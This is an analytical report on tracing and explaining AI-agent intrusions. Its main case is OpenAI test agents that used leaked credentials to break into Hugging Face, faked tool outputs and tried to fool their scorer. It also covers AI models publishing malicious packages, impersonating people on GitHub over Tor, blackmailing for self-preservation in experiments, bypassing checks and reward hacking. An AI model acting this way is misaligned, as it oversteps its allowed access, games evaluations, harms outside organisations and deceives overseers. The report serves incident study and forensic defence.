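OpenAI's records also showed earlier visits to Hugging Face by its agents. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file searched the site with a user's leaked access token. On 26 May, agents used leaked tokens to create a repository there and set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI has found no evidence that these events were part of the July intrusion, but anyone who had read the records would have known that its agents sometimes used other people's credentials on Hugging Face.

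When Hugging Face announced the attack, nobody connected it to OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that the attack had come from OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the inquiry to 16 July.

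On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests within six hours. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI was partly lucky to get this alert, which came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and those attacks had played no part in the intrusion. Without them, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. The company has since expanded its monitoring and calculates that the new version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, although it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

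### The three matches of 20 July

While investigating the alert, OpenAI's security team found that the agents had been storing stolen passwords and attack files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose leaked credentials the agents had found in a public archive.

Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files and contacted the company on 20 July so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. It also reported that its investigation had turned up two other matches, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible.

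A matching credential is stronger evidence when fewer people could have had it. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. A credential taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials came from the dataset or the production systems. The evidence from the Organization 1 account has a similar weakness, because that account's credentials had also leaked. The hostname is less likely to be a coincidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use a package server inside OpenAI's research network.

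Coincidence is very unlikely given all three matches, so they showed that both companies were looking for the same intruder, but not that the intruder belonged to OpenAI. The same matches would have appeared if an outsider had broken into OpenAI's package server and attacked Hugging Face from there. The outsider would have left the server's name in Hugging Face's evidence and could have used the same storage account and stolen credentials.

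OpenAI could settle that because it had transcripts of its own tests, in which its agents found the credentials, passed them on and used them.

OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname, so Hugging Face may have had it for some time before 20 July. An investigator who found only the hostname might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was another victim.

### Seven hundred agents behind somebody else's machine

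Hugging Face's timeline refers to its attacker as "the agent", but about 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave outside researchers access to its records for the investigation. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began around 8 July, and about 1,200 of these exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the shared message board by 13 July. OpenAI's own report gives no number for the agents in the attack, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

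The agents ran on two models. The unreleased prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, found the main route into Hugging Face's production systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part. One agent using Sol tested leaked credentials and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another repeated the prototype's break-in on a different server. Two more copied small amounts of data from protected datasets, ten rows in one case.

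Trying to identify the models by their style would not have helped Hugging Face much. Investigators might have matched some of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, but any of OpenAI's customers could have been using that model. The investigators had no samples of the prototype's work to compare with the other actions, because only a few people inside OpenAI had used it.

Network addresses were misleading too. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was running a public service for CyberGym exercises. On 9 July an OpenAI agent took control of the customer's rented machine, and the agents then used it as their base for the attack. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was secure throughout. An investigator following the address would have reached Modal first and then the customer, who was in the same position as Karen, the 84-year-old whose computer the hacker used in Lin's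 example.

Once the agents controlled servers inside Hugging Face, they left instructions for those servers in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. The servers fetched the instructions and put the results in the same dataset. Anyone watching the traffic would mostly have seen one part of Hugging Face connecting to another. In other cases the agents went through public web tools, such as a service that takes screenshots of web pages.

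The agents also shared what they stole. On 11 July, one of them obtained a credential for Hugging Face's production systems and posted it on the message board, where an agent in a separate test found it and used it to collect cloud storage keys. Hugging Face's logs would show whose credential had been used, but not which agent stole it or which one logged in. Inside OpenAI, the agents shared an Artifactory password, so the company needed the transcripts to tell them apart.

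The logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the hijacked machine also exposed the agents. A human intruder might have left the logs there too, but one who expected a police investigation would have had a strong reason to wipe the machine. The agents tried to hide some of their actions, mainly from the software that scored their tests. METR found that an agent had faked the result of a command in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data.

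These gaps make it harder to tell exactly which agent ran which command, but they affect identification of the operator much less, because Hugging Face's logs and the files in the Organization 1 account were independent of the transcripts. To hide OpenAI's part in the attack, the agents would have had to falsify all of these records consistently.

### Anthropic's search for victims

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to work in the opposite direction, searching its own transcripts for victims. Anthropic began on 23 July with the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

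The victims had suffered real intrusions. In one incident, Claude extracted passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. Claude used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, which may be one reason the victims overlooked the intrusions.

In the third incident, an outsider who noticed the attack might still have learned little about its source. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its malicious Python package, automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it, including one belonging to a security company whose credentials the model stole and used. An investigator who looked up the uploader would have found an account registered with a free email address. Looking for a motive would not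 have helped either, because the model hadn't known that the security company existed. Network addresses might have led to Irregular, the company that had built the test environment, and through it to Anthropic.

In August, while gathering transcripts for a review by METR, Anthropic found more transcripts of runs with internet access, which its search had missed. They recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, about seven months earlier.

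Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it started the larger search, so the headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, has the order wrong.

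The larger search is still useful as a check for further cases. It found all four known incidents, which is a good sign, but four is a small sample. A search with only a 47% chance of catching any one incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time, assuming independence, so the result is compatible with a search that misses roughly half of all such incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, which makes them an easier test than an unknown fifth.

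A public network address in a transcript is evidence of where a request went, whatever the agent wrote about it, so searching by address can find incidents that a model judging the agent's reasoning would miss. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read the chain of thought, they missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor as well. Searching by address works best when agents don't try to hide their actions, and Anthropic found that Claude never did. OpenAI's agents encrypted much of what they sent and would have been harder to find this way.

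Anthropic could have made all these discoveries earlier. It concedes that, except for some high-risk tests, it generally ran automated checks only after tests had finished, and only on a sample of the transcripts.

### Invented people on GitHub

AISI found its own incident through network monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the agent's activity and found the malicious code it had submitted to the GitHub project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all runs and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

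AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated searches and expert reading. In the ten runs where agents had gone beyond their task, it counted 19 separate actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent following a single plan, so they are weak evidence of how often either model goes beyond its task.

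The attack would have looked to people on GitHub like the work of several humans. The agent created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

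The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found these and took over the accounts. An investigator therefore could not assume that each account belonged to only one run, or that different accounts belonged to different runs.

The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and this would have made the accounts hard for GitHub to trace. But Tor traffic was unusual enough on AISI's own network to set off an alarm. AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report in early August, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

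AISI was operating Mythos 5 in this case, so an investigator who somehow recognised the model from its writing would have gone first to Anthropic, the wrong organisation. Anthropic's account records would probably then have led the investigator to AISI.

### Identifying operators who don't know or don't tell

The operator in each of these cases was identified without rerunning an agent or explaining its choices. The link between OpenAI and Hugging Face came from matching credentials, a hostname and an account name, which would have matched whatever route the agents had taken. Anthropic and AISI found the attacks in their own transcripts. Researchers restarted some of the agents and studied their reasoning only after the operators were known.

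This supports the view that attribution can succeed without an explanation of the agent's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how often attribution will succeed, because every operator in these cases kept records and chose to come forward. Hugging Face came closest to identifying an operator from outside, but it still needed a call from OpenAI to do so.

If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face would still have had the logs from the hijacked machine, the name of OpenAI's server and signs that the intruder was unusually interested in hacking exercises. Police could have asked Modal for records of who had connected to its customer's machine. Some of those connections would probably have led to public relay services and others towards OpenAI, which should have been enough to question the company. OpenAI could have replied that somebody had hijacked its server, and outsiders would have found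 this hard to disprove. A court could have demanded the transcripts, but if OpenAI had deleted them or never kept any, the investigation might have ended with only a strong suspicion.

Silence from Anthropic would have hidden its models' intrusions far more effectively. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not known there was anything to investigate, so nobody would have asked for its transcripts. Without transcripts, Anthropic itself would not have known about the attacks.

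The clearest difference between these cases and attacks by people is that the operators didn't know about their own attacks. The members of a criminal group know what they have done, and police can question them, read their messages or persuade one of them to talk. These methods don't work on an operator who doesn't know. Surveillance of OpenAI's managers on 17 July would not have produced a confession, because they thought they might be among the victims. The agents' unpredictability makes attribution harder here, because nobody had expected them to attack Hugging Face and so nobody was checking the records for it.

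Schneier thinks the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The technical evidence could have been the same, except that Hugging Face's files would have contained the name of a Chinese laboratory's server. American investigators would have had no easy way to obtain the transcripts and little reason to believe that a test had gone wrong. The company might not have known the truth either, and an honest denial would have looked like a cover-up. Its best defence might have been the five datasets, since a spy who had broken into Hugging Face would probably have looked for more than the answers to a hacking exercise.

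More incidents may be found. OpenAI acknowledged in late July that its models had used leaked credentials to enter a few other accounts during unrelated tests. The Next Web reports that outside researchers have since counted at least ten sites that OpenAI's agents used but the company had not disclosed.

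## Explaining afterwards why an agent acted as it did

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out who was behind the July intrusion before they understood why the agents had attacked. A full explanation has to cover what happened, what the agents were aiming for, and what gave them that aim. For example, a log can show that an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face early on 11 July, but not whether it wanted test answers, passwords or something else. Evidence of an aim usually comes from what the agent wrote and which options it chose. It usually takes experiments to find the cause of the aim, which might be the wording of the task, a message from another agent or a habit acquired in training.

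The reason an agent acted as it did affects what its developer should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting code that monitors the model. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, the company can block destructive commands until a user approves them. If the model was trying to avoid monitoring, it will probably find a way around the block. The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent.

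The essay lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after finding fake defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception, but Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the material for an attempt to plant malicious instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. The list doesn't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless, since the essay collects cases that support its point, but it is a good reason not to infer a motive from an action alone.

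### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have made the most thorough attempt to establish the agents' aims. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free GPT-5.6 Sol use for the analysis.

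To study motives, the investigators picked 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for new arrivals, on the morning of 11 July. An AI model then tagged every reason each agent gave in its reasoning. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer (the software that marks the exercises) or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in credentials and infrastructure. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

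These tags overlap, so at least 86 of the 100 agents must have wanted both information about the scorer and either solutions or earlier attempts. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

This differs from the first accounts of the attack. OpenAI announced in July that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise said that the AI thought the company might have the answer key. In its August technical report, OpenAI mentioned attempts to trick the scorer but still described the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online.

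METR's account fits the agents' earlier behaviour better. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without breaking into anything, so they had little need to steal it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

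The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. If OpenAI had told them how it marked the exercises, many might have cheated inside the test and never attacked Hugging Face. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by restarting some of the agents with one extra sentence in their instructions explaining the marking.

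One of the agents that coordinated the cheating also acted as we would expect if METR's account is right. It sent other agents to search Hugging Face's network for a connection to the servers that ran the exercises, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none. This evidence is useful because it comes from the agent's actions as well as its writing.

The split between 60% and 30% is less reliable than the general finding that the scorer mattered. Records of earlier attempts could contain both solutions and clues about scoring, and METR considers the two motives hard to separate. The sample also covers agents that joined an attack already under way. The search for Hugging Face credentials had begun two days earlier, after an agent found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym exercises.

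The agents mostly knew they were exceeding their task. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By the essay's definition, this was misalignment rather than a mistake. But the agents rarely wrote about deceiving people. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents sent an alert.

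### Gaps in the investigation

Reconstructing even the order of events took considerable work. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. The order matters because a message can only have persuaded an agent to attack if the agent read it before deciding.

Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. To measure the gap, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It found the action for 93 of them and a likely author for six more, and estimated that it had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified.

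The investigation would have been much weaker if it had ended after two days, as originally planned. Until their third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which were chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion and held about 30% of the relevant activity. A search for deception had missed the falsified entries, which were found on the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

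Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only selected passages. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR caught errors in their work and expects that others remain. It also noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The figures on motive may have the same problems, because they came from the same kind of analysis and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

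GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but could not rule this out. Using another developer's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but the analysis could still have been unreliable.

The investigators could read about the behaviour of the unreleased prototype behind the other 95% of the agents, but they could not experiment on it. OpenAI had locked away its weights by 23 July, a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, and said that its own researchers had no access either. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

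Readers of the published report have less evidence than the investigators did. METR had included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 and asked for paraphrases of the rest.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

METR's findings on motive rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A common test is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason mention their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time.

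Reasoning that leaves something out may still influence what the model does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The hint test shows that reasoning is often incomplete. Researchers test whether it is necessary by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such experiments, describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

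An agent's written reasoning is more likely to reflect how it acted when the task is difficult. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. Breaking into a company over several days takes a lot of planning, and an agent would struggle to do it without writing the plan down. The Hugging Face agents' reasoning about how to attack is therefore probably a good guide to what they were doing. Their reasons for attacking are less certain, because an agent can carry out a plan without correctly stating why it adopted it.

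In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning. They collected 40 questions where a hint had pushed a model towards a wrong answer, and for each they chose one chain of thought that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the first few sentences of that reasoning and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the wrong answer more often as they supplied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For instance, the model wrote "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

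An investigator who read one of these chains of thought might therefore find no single sentence that was obviously wrong. The same could be true if the agent had read hundreds of messages about attacking Hugging Face. Only 21 of METR's 100 agents mentioned helping others as a reason, but the messages may have influenced many more.

METR looked for agents that planned to falsify their chains of thought and found none. This is reassuring about deliberate lies, but it reveals little about influences the agents did not mention.

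### Restarting a run with one thing changed

Researchers can test a stated reason by resampling, which means restarting a run many times from the same point. They cut the transcript there, restore the agent's full context, and count how often the continuations end in the bad action. They then change one thing, such as an instruction, and count again. If nothing else has changed and there are enough runs, the difference between the two rates measures the effect of that change.

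*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats non-determinism as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. That limit applies to a single rerun, which may differ from the original by chance. Resampling, or rerunning the agent many times, estimates how often it acts the same way. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 repeatedly and found that the attack on the GitHub project was not a chance result. Other models attacked at much lower rates, which suggests that the choice of model was a large part of the cause.

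Macar and colleagues used resampling to check whether models that blackmail people do so to save themselves. Four models were given an invented scenario in which they could threaten to expose an employee's affair. Their reasoning sometimes included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". For each model, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. When they removed an idea, it often reappeared a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until it was absent from the whole text.

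Removing the statements about survival made almost no difference to the outcomes. Macar and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and got values of about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes, a shift from 50% to 54% would give about 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The statements about survival were probably rationalisations, although an investigator reading the transcript could easily have taken them for the motive.

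The way researchers change the text also matters, because a clumsy change can make an important cause look irrelevant. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail, the insertions had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

Researchers can change the prompt instead. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, then let it discover that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethical content, about three times the drop from any other single change. Yet the model gave another reason more often than ethics.

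Ethics was not the only cause either. The model disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 23% when it was going to a regulator and 11% when it was going to landlords. Ethics alone should have produced more even rates. The recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered too. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together.

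Testing one factor at a time can miss such combinations. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it did after Aditya and Gerson removed several other motives. According to the warning-shot essay, a change may also remove only part of the intended factor or accidentally alter something else. For this reason, *Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding the causes of suspicious behaviour, relies on agreement between several independent experiments.

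One of its cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to save a code change, but a check blocked it because of existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and it often wrote that fixing them would be a lot of work. If avoiding work was the real reason, fewer errors should have led to fewer bypasses, and they did. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not tend to hide its shortcuts, but the researchers treat this as weak evidence of innocence because the model might have suspected a test.

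These experiments use small, artificial environments that researchers can reset. Restarting an agent halfway through the Hugging Face attack would require the prototype, the message board as it was at that moment, and a convincing copy of Hugging Face's systems with their old flaws. Using the real systems would risk another attack.

### The probability that an instruction caused a particular case

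Suppose an agent has deleted a customer database after its operator told it not to stop until it had finished. Investigators restart it 1,000 times with this instruction and 1,000 times without it. The agent deletes the database in 20 runs with the instruction and 2 runs without it. About 2 of the 20 deletions would therefore have happened anyway, and the probability that the instruction caused a given deletion is

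(20 − 2) / 20 = 0.9

or 90%. In general, if the rate is p₁ with the instruction and p₀ without it, the probability is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

This assumes that the restarted runs resemble the real case and that the investigators changed only the instruction. It also assumes that the instruction never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. If it sometimes does, fewer than 2 of the 20 deletions would have happened anyway, and the probability is between 90% and 100%.

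The counts are also subject to chance. With only 20 and 2 deletions, the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 59% to 99%. Ten times as many runs with the same rates would narrow it to about 84–94%. Measuring an effect on a rare action can therefore take thousands of runs even when the effect is large, which is expensive if each run lasts hours.

The warning-shot essay cites an experiment with a bigger effect, in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when its prompt told it to consider what the situation meant for its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. Under the same assumptions, about 79% of the blackmail in the runs with the instruction happened because of it.

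These probabilities can add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of responsibility. If the agent could delete the database only because somebody had left an administrator's password in a file, removing the password would prevent every deletion. The probability that the password caused the deletion would then be 100%, and the probability that the instruction caused it would be 90%. Both figures can be correct because the deletion usually needed the password and the instruction together.

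The 90% is also an average over many runs. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes a method for estimating what one particular run would have done under a different instruction. It keeps the randomness behind the original choice of tokens and changes only the prompt, like replaying a backgammon game with the same dice rolls but a different opening move. The investigator also needs a model of how the world would have responded to the agent's new actions, which is much harder to obtain for a company's network than for a board game.

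### How OpenAI explains the attack

OpenAI had access to the prototype's training records, so it could investigate causes that METR could not. It attributes the attack to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led other agents away from their goals.

The evidence that impossible tasks led the agents to misbehave is fairly strong. The exercises that agents discussed on the message board were overwhelmingly ones that no OpenAI model has solved. These exercises were unsolvable before the agents began to misbehave, so the misbehaviour cannot have caused the difficulty. OpenAI could test the explanation further by replacing the unsolved exercises with solvable ones and checking whether the agents still misbehaved.

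OpenAI also traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model high scores on tasks. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it read the original, copied the code and earned a high score. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, although the site had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator privileges on the machine and changed its clock. The training rewarded behaviour like this, so the model may have learned to look for similar workarounds.

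OpenAI then searched its training records for similar behaviour. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the prototype, and in at least one run, so did attempts to probe systems outside the task. In the run that OpenAI examined for unauthorised communication between agents, the overall rate stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they applied the habit elsewhere.

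This is plausible, but rising rates do not prove that the rewards caused the change. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have been finding opportunities it had missed before. A better test would be to repeat some of the training without rewarding the cheating, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Another test, which would take less compute, would be to start earlier versions of the model from the same point in an attack and compare how often they continued.

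The closest OpenAI came to such an experiment was comparing the plain test prompts with its harness and system prompt for customers. If attacks do fall 100-fold with the customer version, then by the formula above, the customer version would have prevented 99% of the attacks that occur under the test prompts. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

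### Finding the agent and the step responsible

When several agents work together, an investigator may also want to know which of them caused a failure and when. Researchers call this task automated failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as finding the earliest step in a transcript whose error ultimately made the system fail. "Step accuracy" is the share of cases in which a method identifies that step, and "agent accuracy" is the share in which it identifies the agent that took it.

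Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step. If five agents each take ten steps, a random guess finds the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which contains 184 failures labelled by people, according to *DeFA* (2026). *BLADE* (2026) describes Zhang and colleagues' basic methods, in which a language model reads the whole transcript at once, goes through it step by step or repeatedly narrows down the part that contains the error.

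Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best of these methods found the right step only about 14% of the time. Later researchers have tried to follow how an error spreads from step to step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes this approach and outperforms the other methods it tests at finding the step, but every method it tests is still markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

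Human labels are a weak standard because the people who wrote them also had to infer the cause from a transcript. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids this by starting with successful runs. Researchers insert one error into a run and keep the result only if the run then fails, so they know what caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the collection contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent systems. This method is clearly better, but real failures have no inserted error to find and often build up from several small ones. *DeFA* notes that even some of the artificial failures have more than one acceptable answer.

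Methods also do better if they are given what the right result would have been, which a real investigator may not have. *BLADE* therefore compares methods without giving them the correct answers or any information that would reveal where the researchers had inserted an error.

Shah uses resampling to find the responsible step. In his example, a customer-service agent reads a message that contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund the customer, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made its decision one step before the refund command, even though the command is the obvious step to blame.

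Restarting the agent from each step can show which one led to the refund, but it can also make a harmless step look like the cause. Restarting from the order lookup, for example, also gives the agent another chance to make the later decision. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a restart still significantly changes the outcome. After that step, the agent issues the refund almost regardless of what happens next.

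This rule cannot divide responsibility between two steps that cause a failure only together. Suppose a run fails only if both steps go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. Redoing either step alone in a failed run reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 percentage points. The two effects add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps reduces the chance only to 9%, a fall of 91 points.

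Shah solves this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over every order in which the steps could be redone. Redoing either step first reduces the chance of failure by 70 percentage points, and redoing the other one second reduces it by another 21. Each step's average is 45.5 points, and the two now add up to 91. In an artificial test with these odds, Shah's software estimated 44 and 45. The software has not been shown to work on anything like a real attack, because the demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out actions with lasting effects on outside systems.

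Even a perfect method might not find a single responsible step in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent started the main message board about five hours after other agents had independently set up a different one. If OpenAI had stopped that agent before its first message, the others might have used the earlier board and made many of the same discoveries. Correcting only the step that a method identified would still have left tens of thousands of agents sharing a package service, many of them with tasks they could not solve.

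## Logging, replay and identification of agents

Some questions about the Hugging Face attack remain open because the transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions and investigators could not rerun the prototype. An operator can avoid many such gaps by deciding before a run what to save.

### What a useful record contains

An investigator needs enough information to follow a run and, if possible, to repeat it.

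| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | Which model acted, and can anyone run the same one again? |
| Version of the harness and its tools | What was the agent able to do, and which software carried out its requests? |
| All instructions, including messages from other agents | What did the operator ask for, and what came from somebody else? |
| Sampling settings, seed and batch size | Can the model produce the same tokens again? |
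| The model's replies, with any written reasoning | What did the agent ask to do, and what reason did it give? |
| Each tool call, with its details, result and time | What happened, and in what order? |
| Credentials used and approvals given | Whose access did the agent use, and did a person allow it? |
| State of the environment before the run and at important steps | What could the agent see, and where could a rerun start? |

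Some log fields are easy to get wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes logs that gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent a temperature and the models had run at the provider's default. An investigator who trusted those logs would have rerun the agents under the wrong conditions. Logs should therefore record the settings that the software actually sent.

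Logs also need to record the details of each tool call. An entry showing that an agent sent an email is of little use without the recipient. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for authorising agents sets seven minimum fields for an audit log, which include the requested action but not specifics such as the recipient.

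*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that keeps separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and its effect. An investigator can then tell whether the model made a bad request or the harness carried out a reasonable one badly. The system also records which documents the agent had read and which other agent, if any, had given it the task.

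Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of the record because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to log it. Omitting it is reasonable when the record is meant to settle who did what, but METR would have had very little evidence about motive without it. An operator who may want to know why an agent acted should therefore keep the reasoning where the contract allows.

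The law firm Alston & Bird advises companies to keep records of permissions and security alerts, which can show what a company intended and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

### Playing back a run and running it again

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a full server. The model's first reply contains a request to list the largest folders, and the harness returns "logs, 12 GB" and "old, 40 GB". The model's second reply contains a request to delete "old". The harness deletes the folder, which held the only copies of the company's invoices, and the model's final reply states that 40 GB has been freed.

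In playback, the investigator's software steps through the saved run without calling the model. It shows, in order, the first prompt, the first reply, the result of the listing command, the request to delete the folder and the final report, without running either command. The sequence is the same every time, however random the model is, because the software reads the model's choices from the record.

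If the record is accurate and complete, playback proves that the agent deleted the folder after seeing its name and size but without opening it. It does not show how likely the deletion was or whether a clearer instruction would have prevented it.

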